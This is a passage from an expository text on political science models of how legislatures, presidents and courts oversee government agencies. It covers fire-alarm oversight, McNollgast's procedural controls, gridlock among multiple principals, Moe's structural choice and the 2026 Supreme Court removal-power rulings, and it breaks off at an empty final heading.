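**Oversight and the incentive to build capacity.** An agency may invest in expertise to protect its decisions from reversal, a problem Ian Turner explored in *Political Agency, Oversight, and Bias* (2019). This can work against allies, as the following example shows. An overseer with an ideal point of 0 can strike down an agency's rule and restore an old policy whose outcome is −2, which gives the overseer a loss of 4. Every agency aims at its own ideal point. The outcome of its rule varies around that point with a variance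 of 3, or 1 if the agency invests 2.5 in capacity. The overseer can see whether it has invested.

An agency with a bias of 0.5 does not invest, because the overseer will accept its rule anyway, with a loss of 0.25 + 3 = 3.25. If the agency's bias is 1.2, the overseer's loss without the investment would be 4.44, and the overseer would strike down the rule. The agency invests to prevent this, which reduces the loss to 2.44, so the overseer is better off with the more biased of these two agencies. An agency with a bias of 2 does not invest, because the overseer would strike down its rule even after the investment.

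**Agencies with a hierarchy.** Jo divides the agency into a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate makes the first decision, and the boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort. The subordinate therefore picks the outcome it likes best among those the boss will tolerate.

In a simple example, a legislature has an ideal point of 0, career staff have an ideal point of 2, and a boss intervenes only if the outcome is more than 1 away from the boss's own ideal point. A boss who shares the legislature's ideal point will get an outcome of 1, while a boss at −1 will get an outcome of 0. The legislature should therefore appoint a boss whose ideal point is farther from the staff's than its own is.

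A new boss may also leave policy unchanged. Any boss between 1 and 3 will accept the staff's preferred outcome of 2, so replacing a boss at 3 with one at 1 makes no difference. This could help explain why Bismarck's ministries continued as before after he left. The boss never overrules the staff in this model, even when the threat of being overruled moves the outcome from 2 to 0, so the number of reversals would be a poor measure of control.

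Bendor and Meirowitz include commitment among the institutional features that affect delegation. A principal that would abandon a useful policy when the time came to carry it out may gain by delegating to an agent who would still want to carry it out. The usual example is a conservative central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

Banks's audit game offers another. The legislature lost 4,000 there because it could not commit itself to auditing, and an auditor who shared its view of costs would do no better. A zealous auditor who checked all 300 high-cost claims would cost 3,000 but deter every agency from lying, saving the legislature 1,000. In Mookherjee's *Delegation as Commitment*, a government with a similar problem over tax audits delegates them to a manager and rewards the manager according to publicly visible totals. This achieves as much as full commitment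 would, but the government could not achieve it by keeping authority and committing itself to the same totals.

Anesi and Seidmann replace the continuous range with a small, fixed number of equally likely conditions. They compare the problem to a murder trial in which jurors with doubts might compromise on a lesser charge. A judge can prevent this by telling them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

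If the condition can be only 0, 0.5 or 1, and the agent's bias is 0.2, the principal can permit only those three decisions. At a condition of 0, the agent wants 0.2, and the closest permitted decision is 0. The same happens at the other conditions, so the principal always gets its ideal policy. At a bias of 0.3, the agent would choose 0.5 when the condition is 0, and 1 when it is 0.5, so the principal's best three decisions to permit become about 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. At a bias of 0.4, they are 0.1, 0.7 and 1.1. The agent still has three options in both cases, but all are higher. The prediction that more biased agents get less discretion therefore fails for small changes in bias, although the principal still prefers to appoint the less biased agent.

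The same paper shows that a principal is not always better off with the best-informed agent at a given level of bias. Suppose there are four possible conditions, 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and the bias is 0.4. The best menu for a fully informed agent is 0.2, 0.6 and about 0.87, which gives the principal an expected loss of 0.042. If the agent is an amateur who cannot distinguish 0 from ⅓, the principal can offer a menu of 0.27 and 0.87. The amateur will choose 0.27 in both of those cases, whereas an expert would choose 0.87 at ⅓, and the principal's expected loss falls to 0.033. The result depends on which conditions the amateur cannot distinguish, but it means that evidence that loyal appointees know less than career officials does not prove that presidents are sacrificing good decisions for loyalty.

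### What the principal knows about the agent's bias

Legislators can influence an agency's bias as well as respond to it. Kathleen Bawn (1995) studied how they do so through administrative procedures, which determine whether an agency hears mainly from industry, from congressional committees or from its own professionals. According to Wikisum's *Political control versus expertise*, a set of student notes on her article, legislators face a tradeoff because an independent agency can use more knowledge about the effects of policy, but they are less sure what it will want.

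In the standard model, these two uncertainties add up. Suppose strict procedures leave a variance of 2 in the effects of policy and 0.5 in the agency's ideal point, while independence leaves 0.5 in the effects and 1.5 in the ideal point. If the agency's ideal point matches the legislature's on average in both cases, the legislature's expected loss is 2.5 under strict control and 2 under independence. If a possible change of president raises the variance of the independent agency's ideal point to 3, the expected loss under independence rises to 3.5, and strict control is better. A legislature may therefore impose strict procedures on an expert agency even when the two currently agree.

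In Bawn's model, the legislature knows only the range of ideal points its agency may have. In the other models here, the principal generally knows *b* exactly, and the agent has private information only about the condition or about how much it cares and learns. In Gailmard and Patty's model, for instance, the legislature does not know whether an official is a zealot, but it knows what policy a zealot would want.

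A legislature that misjudges *b* may still do better by delegating than by deciding alone. If it believes the bias is 0.1 and sets a cap of 0.9 when the true bias is 0.3, it loses 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the right cap, but it would lose more by deciding alone. Uncertainty about preferences can even be a reason to offer more choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who needs approval from someone whose ideal point the proposer does not know. Under reasonable conditions, the proposer's best offer is to let that person choose any policy between the existing one and the proposer's favourite.

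An agency's bias, *b*, is hard to estimate from its decisions alone, because an agency that chooses 0.7 may be unbiased and facing a condition of 0.7, or it may have a bias of 0.2 and be facing a condition of 0.5. Observing more decisions helps only if there is an independent measure of the conditions the agency faced, such as the judgement of outside scientists who do not share its aims.

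## Formal models: patrols, alarms and procedural rules

A legislature can check an agency's decisions by gathering the facts itself or by relying on outsiders who already have them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named these methods police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight, terms that political scientists still use. In police-patrol oversight, legislators regularly inspect agencies on their own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let affected people and groups find out what an agency is doing and challenge it, and they step in only after somebody complains.

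### Why legislators should prefer alarms

Patrols take up legislators' time, and taxpayers pay for the staff. Congress still funds some large ones, including its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Niskanen Center, a think tank, reports that GAO identified $62.7 billion in savings in fiscal 2025, or $68 for every dollar of its budget. With alarms, the people who watch the agency and complain, and the courts that hear their cases, supply most of the time and money.

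Legislators also have a political reason to prefer alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz assume that members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they look for problems they can get credit for solving. Suppose a committee oversees 100 programmes, five of which have gone wrong, and only two of the five upset anybody whose support the members need. If the committee inspects every programme for a day, it spends 100 days and finds all five faults. If it waits for complaints and spends five days on each, it spends 10 days and finds the two that matter to its members. The other three faults continue, but the members lose no support they need.

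McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, adds that legislators can judge whether an agency is serving their interests without mastering the technical details of policy. A complaint from a group they know may give them enough information.

The theory answered scholars who thought Congress neglected oversight. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, these critics variously argued that policy had become too complex for legislators, that Congress wanted to keep agencies out of politics, or that its committees were too scattered to oversee them. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics had been looking only for patrols. Officials who know that a complaint will bring trouble will avoid provoking one, so a committee may control an agency well while holding very few hearings on it.

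Observational equivalence remains a problem, since a committee that relies on alarms and one that neglects oversight would both hold few hearings. The theory more usefully predicts that legislators will respond when a group they care about complains. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that this response depends on individual legislators choosing to intervene, and that scholars knew much less about those choices than about the rules that make complaints possible. The premise that Congress does little active oversight may also be wrong, since Selin's *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found much more frequent and varied oversight than scholars had assumed.

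Another weakness is that McCubbins and Schwartz assume that agencies act as agents of Congress. An agency that does not fear Congress has no reason to worry when people complain to Congress about it.

### When an alarm is worth believing

People who complain about an agency may be lying. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that anyone who knows more than the legislature has an opportunity to mislead it, so legislators need to know whether that person has a motive to do so.

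Suppose that complaining costs a group 5 in staff time and legal fees, and that intervention by Congress is worth 20 to the group whether or not the complaint is true. Congress catches half of all false complaints and ignores the ones it catches. A false complaint therefore brings in 10 on average, for a net gain of 5. If a caught group also suffers a penalty of 12, perhaps because members stop taking its calls, the average penalty is 6 and the group loses 1 on average by lying. An honest complaint still yields a net gain of 15.

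The penalty greatly affects what Congress learns. If an agency issues 100 rules and 20 of them depart from the law, a group that faces no penalty will complain about all 100. Congress catches 40 of the 80 false complaints and intervenes in the other 60 cases, 40 of them wrongly. With the penalty, the group complains only about the 20 bad rules, so its silence about the other 80 is evidence that they follow the law.

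A penalty that deters one group may not deter another. If intervention is worth 60 instead of 20, a false complaint still yields a net gain of 19 with the penalty of 12, and the penalty would have to exceed 50 to make lying unprofitable. Alternatively, if Congress caught 90% of false complaints, the original penalty would be more than enough. Congress could also raise the cost of complaining. At any cost above 10, a group that values intervention at 20 would lose by complaining falsely, even without a penalty, but a group with a genuine grievance worth 8 would then keep quiet.

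Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that can help a legislature learn from an alarm:

- The group expects a penalty for lying.
- Somebody with inside knowledge takes an action that is visibly costly. An agency that pays heavily to propose a rule, for instance, probably wants more than a trivial change.
- The group is likely to want the same outcome as the legislature.
- Somebody else may verify what the group says.

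Except in a few extreme cases, none of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient for a legislature to learn from an alarm, but the legislature learns nothing from one when all four are absent.

Their numerical example shows the danger of relying on shared preferences alone. The legislature's ideal point is 0.5 and existing policy is 0.2. An agency with an ideal point of 0.1 proposes 0.1, but the legislature cannot tell where the proposal lies and considers every point from 0 to 1 equally likely. It would accept the proposal, because a random policy is on average 0.25 from its ideal point while existing policy is 0.3 away. A group that also wants 0.1 assures the legislature that the proposal is an improvement. The legislature thinks there is an 80% chance that the group shares its views, so it believes the lie and ends up 0.4 from its ideal point. If the expected penalty for lying is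 0.1, the group gains nothing by lying, so it admits that the proposal is worse and the legislature keeps the existing policy.

GAO can verify a claim, and so can a rival group that would gladly expose a false one. Lupia and McCubbins also point out that lobbyists compete for members' limited time and have reputations to protect. These safeguards work best on issues that matter to several well-informed groups with opposing interests, and are weaker when every organised group wants the same thing.

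### Harms that alarms miss

Even if everyone who raises an alarm is honest, alarms depend on somebody noticing the harm. A person with heart disease cannot tell whether soot caused it, so an agency that sets the soot limit too high may hear few complaints from the people it has hurt. Patrols, such as a study that compares death rates across cities, are better suited to such harms.

People may also notice a harm but have too little at stake to complain. If 1,000 people lose 3 each, none of them will spend 5 on a complaint, although together they lose 3,000. A company that stands to lose 20 will complain. McCubbins acknowledges that legislators risk little by ignoring scattered groups that fail to take part, because such groups are unlikely to become an electoral force.

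Some harms are also irreversible. Once a dam has flooded a valley, a complaint can lead to a hearing or an official's dismissal, but it cannot restore the valley. The prospect of punishment may deter officials from making such decisions carelessly. If it doesn't, only a check before the decision could have prevented the harm.

### How procedures control an agency

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast extended the argument from complaints to the rules agencies must follow when making decisions. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* quotes their hypothesis that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policy. They developed it in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) and later published jointly as McNollgast.

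An agency that works in secret can announce a finished policy after lining up supporters. The House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree to overturn the policy by statute, so the agency is safe if one of them likes the result. Requiring the agency to announce its plans early removes this advantage, because opponents can object before it has committed itself.

Procedures also make it harder for an agency to depart from what the enacting politicians wanted. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast 1999) models two costs, one on every decision and one that grows with the size of the departure.

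A simple example illustrates the second cost. Suppose the politicians want a policy of 0, the agency wants 4, and each side's loss from policy is the squared distance from what it wants, as before. Each layer of procedure adds a loss for the agency equal to the square of its departure from 0, because a larger departure needs more evidence and is harder to defend in court. Each layer also adds a loss of 4 for the politicians through delays and complaints from constituents. Without procedures, the agency chooses 4 and the politicians lose 16. With one layer, the agency chooses 2, and the politicians lose 4 from the policy and 4 from the procedure, for a total of 8. With three layers, the agency chooses 1, but the politicians' total loss rises to 13.

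If the agency wanted 1 instead of 4, the politicians would lose only 1 without procedures, and adding a single layer would leave them worse off. This matches McNollgast's main proposition that politicians will leave an agency free of procedural rules only if they broadly agree among themselves and trust the agency to share their views. Light procedures can therefore reflect trust, and do not show that Congress has given up control.

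McNollgast's third mechanism is deck-stacking, and McCubbins thinks the burden of proof may be its most important tool. The federal drug law requires a company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA had to prove that a new chemical was hazardous before regulating it. Fewer new drugs reached the market in the United States than in other countries, while McCubbins found that EPA had been able to regulate almost none of some 50,000 chemicals. Congress did not substantially change the rule for new chemicals until 2016. These outcomes may reflect the burden of proof, but drugs and industrial chemicals differ in many other ways.

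Congress can also decide who takes part in an agency's decisions. Under its original procedures, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to contract out the writing of safety standards but was not given enough money to cover the cost. Only groups willing to pay for the work themselves could do it, mostly manufacturers' testing organisations and consumer groups. These groups gained much of the commission's power to set its agenda.

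Politicians set up the procedure to give the groups that won the legislative fight an advantage in every later decision, without specifying those decisions in advance. If new facts emerge or the favoured groups change their minds, they can take their demands straight to the agency. Policy can then adjust without a new law, and the politicians may appear to do nothing.

### What notice and comment does

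The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the standard procedure for making federal regulations, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking. In *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, Asimow (1994) describes the steps in this procedure, including some that judges added later. McCubbins explains how such steps could help politicians.

| Step | What the agency must do | How it could help politicians |
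|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish the proposed rule | They learn of it before the agency has finished |
| Disclosure | Release the important data behind it | Critics can check the agency's evidence |
| Comment | Accept written views from anybody interested | Groups reveal who cares, and how much, at their own expense |
| Reasons | Explain the final rule and answer important comments | Departures from the statute become harder to defend |
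| Delay | Publish the rule and usually wait at least 30 days | They have a last chance to object before it takes effect |
| Court review | Defend the rule if somebody sues | Litigants and judges do much of the enforcement |

If the final rule differs too much from the proposal, the agency has to publish it again for comment. This prevents an agency from proposing something harmless and then adopting something else.

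McCubbins also lists a ban on private contacts, which would stop an agency from making secret deals with a group it hopes to mobilise against Congress. But Asimow says outsiders may lobby an agency privately during ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. The ban applies to more formal, trial-like proceedings, so ordinary rulemaking offers weaker protection against secret deals than McCubbins suggests.

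The Act also covers less of what agencies do than its drafters expected. Farber and O'Connell (2014) write in *The Lost World of Administrative Law* that the Act assumes a single agency, led by Senate-confirmed appointees, that carries out a statute through the procedures the statute requires. They find that modern practice differs considerably.

### Protection from later politicians

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, in a 1989 commentary on the McNollgast theory, distinguished bureaucratic drift from coalitional drift, in which later politicians pull policy away from the original agreement. Procedures that make an agency highly responsive to the elected officials who enact a law also make it responsive to their successors, who may dislike the law.

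Suppose the enacting coalition wants a policy of 0, its opponents want 5, and the coalition's loss is the squared distance between the actual policy and 0. An insulated agency would set policy at 2 whoever held power, for a loss of 4. A responsive agency would set policy at 0 while the coalition governed, for no loss, and at 5 once its opponents took over, for a loss of 25. The coalition does better with the insulated agency if its chance of losing power is above 16%, even though that agency is certain to drift.

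McNollgast replies that procedures can guard against both problems. McCubbins argues that procedures rarely change, so the groups they favour keep their influence after the coalition that backed those groups has broken up. Some procedures make it hard even for Congress to redirect an agency. The reply is convincing for burdens of proof and court review, which apply whoever is in office. It is much less convincing for alarms, since Asimow points out that the current legislature decides how to respond to them.

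Coalitional drift also makes the evidence on control harder to interpret, as it did with the soot limit. An agency that refuses to change course after an election may be following its own preferences or those of the politicians who wrote the statute.

### Why Congress passed the Act in 1946

McNollgast's history of the Administrative Procedure Act is largely about coalitional drift. In the 1930s, New Deal Democrats created many regulatory agencies and imposed few procedures on them. They controlled Congress, trusted President Franklin Roosevelt to choose sympathetic administrators and distrusted the courts, which issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws within two years of Roosevelt's inauguration. Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats wanted strict procedures to restrain the agencies. They got the Walter-Logan bill through Congress in 1940, but Roosevelt vetoed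 it.

By 1946 the New Dealers' position was much weaker. Roosevelt was dead, his successor Harry Truman looked vulnerable, and the Democrats were about to lose Congress. A Republican president elected in 1948 could have undone much of the New Deal by appointing hostile administrators. But the courts had become friendly, because Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices and 184 lower-court judges. Procedures that judges enforced would now slow a Republican administration, so New Dealers accepted restraints they had resisted for a decade.

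McNollgast argues that conservatives supported the Act partly because it gave some protection to individual rights and partly because it strengthened Congress as a whole against the president. They might otherwise have preferred to wait for a Republican president with a free hand. Truman may have signed the Act to protect the New Deal or because he knew Congress would override a veto.

The account explains the timing well, including why the same party opposed procedures in 1940 and accepted them in 1946, but the direct evidence of motive is more limited. Congress passed the 1946 Act without a recorded vote, so McNollgast's statistical analysis uses votes on the Walter-Logan bill. It finds that support for New Deal regulation was the dominant influence on those votes. This confirms that legislators saw procedures as a way to affect policy in 1940, but it cannot show why individual Democrats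 changed their minds. Truman won in 1948, so the feared purge never came. McNollgast's later example is the early 1980s, when courts obstructed attempts by President Reagan's appointees to roll back regulations.

### Did legislators intend procedures as control?

Many legal scholars are sceptical. Jerry Mashaw of Yale doubted that political control explained the Act better than ordinary legal ideals such as fairness. Asimow found no evidence in the Act's legislative history that Congress intended it as a means of oversight. He thinks Congress wanted accurate rules made at reasonable cost, and a fair hearing for the people affected.

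McNollgast quotes a Senate committee report that names both fairness and "the effectuation of the declared policy of Congress" as goals. This is evidence that legislators wanted agencies to follow the law, which partly answers Asimow, but the passage does not mention alarms or favoured groups. McNollgast also accepts that the Act served several purposes, and suggests that procedures with both a principled and a political justification are more likely to survive. That is plausible, but it means we can seldom tell from a procedure's wording which purpose mattered more.

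David Spence, another legal scholar, argued that legislators cannot foresee the questions an agency will face, let alone how a procedure will affect each answer. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a good test of this argument, required agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects and made it easier for environmental groups to sue. According to McCubbins, the act helped halt the construction of new nuclear plants after a court applied it to nuclear power in 1971. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed. It seems unlikely that many members of Congress expected this when they voted.

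McCubbins's theory can reasonably be defended, because it requires legislators to foresee only which groups to strengthen. The sponsors in 1969 could know that they were giving environmentalists more influence without knowing how they would use it. But legislators can misjudge even which groups a procedure will strengthen. Ordinary notice and comment is open to a law's opponents on the same terms as its supporters, and Asimow expects it to help whoever is best organised when the agency writes the rule. In one test of deck-stacking, *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* found that the agency running Medicare responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to help. Asimow accepts that Congress sometimes stacks the deck with special procedures beyond the 1946 Act, but he suspects that other special procedures are given as consolation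 to groups that lost the legislative fight.

Agencies can also use procedures for their own purposes. According to Magazinnik's lectures, Rachel Potter argues that agencies respond strategically to procedural rules and benefit from moving first. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 ran to more than 2,400 pages but left the Department of Health and Human Services to decide, in a rule, whether insurers had to cover contraception without charge.

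Asimow's other main objection is the time and money that rulemaking takes. A former general counsel of EPA estimated in the early 1990s that a single rule took the agency about two years and $2 million, even when it hurried. Noll answered that he and his co-authors had never been indifferent to such burdens. McNollgast adds that politicians may find them small compared with the expected losses from an agency they cannot influence.

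But heavy procedures may weaken control by leading agencies to avoid them. California required its agencies to put even informal guidance through full rulemaking and then submit it to a separate office for approval. Asimow found that lawful guidance almost disappeared. Some agencies briefed their staff orally or sent individual letters instead, some issued guidance illegally and hoped nobody would notice, and others provided none. Outsiders could not easily comment on oral briefings or complain about policies they had never seen.

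## Formal models: several principals and the politics of agency design

The House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree to overturn an agency's policy by statute, and these three principals often want different things. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan, in *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (1990), and Thomas Hammond and Jack Knott, in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996), worked out how much freedom this gives the agency.

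### What an agency gains from disagreement

Suppose the House has an ideal point of 2, the Senate 4, the agency 6 and the president 8. The agency sets policy first, and the politicians can change it only by passing a law. If the agency chooses 6, both chambers would like to lower it, but the president would veto the bill. Neither chamber would vote to raise it, so the agency gets its ideal policy. No policy between 2 and 8 can be overturned, because any change would make either the House or the president worse off. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval.

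If an agency with an ideal point of 10 sets policy at 10, the chambers can pass a bill that lowers policy to just above 6, and the president will sign it because the result is slightly closer to 8. The agency does better by choosing 8, because the president will veto any bill that changes it.

| Agency's ideal point | Policy at the start | President moves from 8 to 7 | House moves from 2 to 3 | Senate moves from 4 to 5 |
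|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

All three agencies face the same politicians with the same powers. Yet a researcher who followed them through these changes would conclude that the House runs the agency at 1, the president the one at 10 and nobody the one at 6, while the Senate would seem to have no influence. Hammond and Knott argued that presidential power, congressional dominance and bureaucratic autonomy can all arise from one set of institutions, depending on what each actor wants. Shipan (2004), in *Regulatory Regimes, Agency Actions, and the Conditional Nature of Congressional Influence*, similarly argues that different politicians constrain an agency at different times, and tests this on the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring. A weak average correlation between what Congress wants and what an agency does could therefore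 hide strong influence in some years.

Veto overrides narrow the gridlock interval. If the member whose vote completes a two-thirds majority is at 5 in both chambers, Congress can override the president and lower any policy above 5. The agencies at 6 and 10 then both end up with a policy of 5.

In Ferejohn and Shipan's model, a committee can widen an agency's discretion by keeping a bill off the floor. A committee with an ideal point of 9 would protect an agency that set policy at 10, because if a bill reached the floor, the chambers would cut policy to about 6, which is further from the committee's ideal.

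**Courts** can restrain an agency while the politicians are deadlocked. Suppose the agency's ideal point is 6, the judges' is 3, and striking down the agency's rule would restore an old policy of 2. The judges will accept any policy up to 4, which is as far from 3 as the old policy is, so the agency chooses 4. Gridlock also protects the judges, because the politicians cannot overturn a ruling that leaves policy between 2 and 8.

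Appointments let a president change policy without a statute. If the president can replace an agency head who prefers a policy of 6 with an acting head who prefers 8, policy moves to 8 and Congress cannot move it back. The original head may also choose 8 to keep the job, in which case the president fires no one. If the law protects the head until the Senate confirms a successor, a Senate that prefers 4 will reject any nominee above 6, and policy stays at 6.

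If agencies issue more rules when legislators are deadlocked, officials may be exploiting their freedom, as the gridlock argument holds. But Boushey and McGrath (2016), who studied rulemaking in the American states, point out that agencies may also be meeting demands that legislators have failed to address. Counting rules, the simplest test of the argument, would therefore not distinguish between the two explanations.

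Adding a principal can help the others. Alan Wiseman, in *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* (2009), showed that presidential review of an agency's rules can leave both Congress and the president better off. For example, suppose Congress is too busy to legislate and the president sends back any rule more than 1 away from 8. The agency at 10 then has to settle for 9, which the House, the Senate and the president all prefer. The same review would push an agency at 4 up to 7, which is worse for Congress, so whether review helps Congress depends on which way the agency leans.

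### Overseers who leave the work to one another

Several principals can lose control of an agency even when they agree. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative principals, such as committees, that both value an agency's project and want it done cheaply. Only the agency knows how much of the cost it could avoid. Each committee can pay for an audit, and both learn the result. A legislature can give an agency only one budget, but each committee can reward or punish the agency separately, for example with favours or a humiliating hearing.

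In a simplified version, knowing the agency's true costs is worth 200 to each committee, and an audit succeeds half the time, so one audit is worth 100 to each. If an audit costs 120, neither committee will order it alone, although both would gain by splitting the cost.

More effective audits can reduce the committees' joint gain. Suppose an audit costs only 49. A second audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 50% to 75%, which is worth 50 to the committee that orders it, so both committees audit. Their joint gain is 300 − 98 = 202. If a new method makes each audit succeed 60% of the time, a second audit raises the chance from 60% to 84%, which is worth only 48. One committee then relies on the other's audit, so the chance of learning the truth falls from 75% to 60% and the joint gain falls to 240 − 49 = 191.

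Publicity can solve the problem. In the first example, a committee chair who expected press coverage worth 30 for exposing waste would pay 120 for an audit. Gailmard's model also allows for cases in which committees do as much oversight as they should. But the problem arises with alarms as well as patrols, because a committee has to spend time on a complaint before other committees can benefit from what it learns.

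### A survey of federal executives

In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) tested whether Congress has less influence over an agency when more of its committees oversee that agency. They tried to survey every federal executive who managed programmes during the 2007–2009 Congress, when Democrats controlled both chambers and George W. Bush was president. Of the 6,690 people they approached, 2,225 in 128 agencies and bureaus answered at least some of the questions.

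The survey asked how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over policy decisions in the respondent's agency. Subtracting one answer from the other gave a score from −4 (total domination by Congress) to +4 (total domination by the White House). Respondents also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, using six categories from none to nine or more.

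Across 95 agencies, each step up in the number of committees, such as from "1–2" to "3–4", moved the score 0.22 towards the White House, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Moving from no committees to nine or more had about the same effect as Congress's influence falling from "a good bit" to "some" with the president's unchanged. Among executives within the same agency, each step moved the score only 0.07, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The relationship is real but modest, and the estimate across agencies is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.11.

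Clinton and colleagues found that the result held after they accounted for the number of policy areas an agency covered, its ideology and its importance to Bush's agenda. They also found little sign that committees had become more active in response to growing White House involvement. In the short run, Congress's rules largely fix which committees oversee an agency, so reverse causation seems unlikely.

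They were less able to explain why more committees meant less influence. Of the 30 agencies whose views they could compare with those of their committees, 17 lay between the middle member of the House and the middle member of the Senate. The chambers would therefore have disagreed about which way to move these agencies, as the gridlock argument requires. But the spread of views among an agency's committees had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for the number of committees. That favours Gailmard's explanation, although they call this part of their evidence weak. A natural experiment in India, where some local officials answer to one politician and others to several, allows a firmer test of the effect of having more principals.

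The survey can capture influence that public records miss. An executive who avoids a policy for fear of a committee can report that the committee has influence, even if it never holds a hearing. However, the score only compares the influence of the two principals and does not measure how much control they have together. It therefore cannot distinguish an agency that Congress and the White House both firmly control from one that ignores them both, since each would score zero.

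Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, agrees that Congress is badly organised for oversight but finds that oversight still significantly affects what agencies do. Members may also have good reasons to keep oversight organised this way. A seat on one of the 108 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the Department of Homeland Security gave a member access to grants for the district and a platform on a prominent issue, even if Congress as a whole lost influence.

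### Agencies that opponents help to design

Terry Moe raised a more basic objection in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). He argued that politicians give up some control of an agency on purpose when they create it, through the political fight over its design, which he called structural choice. Gridlock and neglected oversight, by contrast, explain how politicians lose control they want to keep.

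One reason is coalitional drift. To protect an agency from later politicians, the winners of a legislative fight give it fixed terms, detailed instructions and limits on political interference, even though these also restrict their own side. Moe added that American lawmaking gives opponents many chances to block a bill, so the winners usually have to compromise with people who would prefer the agency not to exist. These opponents ask for features that will make the agency slow, divided and easy to challenge.

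Suppose a fully effective agency would make a law's supporters better off by 100 and its opponents worse off by 100. The opponents can block the bill, but public anger would then leave them worse off by 40. They will therefore accept an agency that is 40% effective, and the supporters will take that over nothing, although neither side would have designed such an agency.

One of Moe's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work. Trade unions wanted one strong agency inside the Department of Labor because they saw the department as friendly. Business groups and the Nixon administration wanted to keep most of the power out of that department. The compromise of 1970 let the department write and enforce safety standards, but gave research to an institute in another department and appeals to a separate three-member commission. States could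 also run their own programmes. This division made it harder for a hostile labour secretary to take over the whole system, but it also hindered a sympathetic one from running it well.

If Moe is right, poor performance is weak evidence that officials have escaped control. OSHA might take years to issue a standard because its staff are slack, because a president has told them to slow down, or because Congress gave it a structure that makes quick decisions difficult.

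Defenders of principal-agent theory can reply that choosing an agency's structure is itself a form of control. The politicians who enacted the law made that choice, and in McNollgast's account politicians also use procedures to control agencies. On this view, the principal is the whole coalition whose votes were needed to pass the law, including its reluctant members, and a cumbersome agency is what that coalition agreed to.

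The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since almost any structure would count as what some coalition wanted. It also obscures the fact that McNollgast expects procedures to help the groups that won, while Moe expects some of them to help the groups that lost. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's duty to contract out its safety standards could fit either account, because it gave some groups control of the agenda and made it harder for the commission to act. Records of who proposed and who resisted each clause would be better evidence than the finished statute.

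### The end of removal protection

For most of the past century, Congress could protect an agency from presidents by limiting their power to fire its leaders. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He alleged none of the three grounds.

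On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the restriction was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction. Courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trump had also fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

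Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion argues that protecting an agency from the president does not free it from politics and often just makes it more subservient to Congress. The survey by Clinton and colleagues supports part of this argument. Executives in independent commissions scored 0.78 closer to Congress than those in otherwise similar agencies, more than three times the effect of a one-step change in the number of committees. But because the score is relative, it could reflect greater congressional influence over these commissions or merely less presidential influence.

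Removal protection never gave the FTC full autonomy. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, noted that presidents already chose its chair and could influence it through the budget, and that its priorities changed between administrations. An agency could also be independent without formal protection. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, pointed out that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission does not explicitly limit removal, yet the commission had generally operated as an independent agency.

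The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), it ruled 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to fire over alleged mortgage fraud, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. It held that Congress may let presidents remove governors only "for cause", and that a president must first give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or would justify firing her.

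The Court relied on the history of the first national banks, whose independence Congress had guaranteed because even a suspicion of political manipulation could damage public confidence in them. This reasoning resembles the commitment argument for a conservative central banker. The objection that independence from the president strengthens Congress applies less to the Federal Reserve than to the FTC, because the Federal Reserve sets its own budget. Congress may not be able to make other regulators independent by moving their powers to the Federal Reserve, because a footnote in the ruling leaves open whether it could take on new powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

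### What Congress is likely to do now

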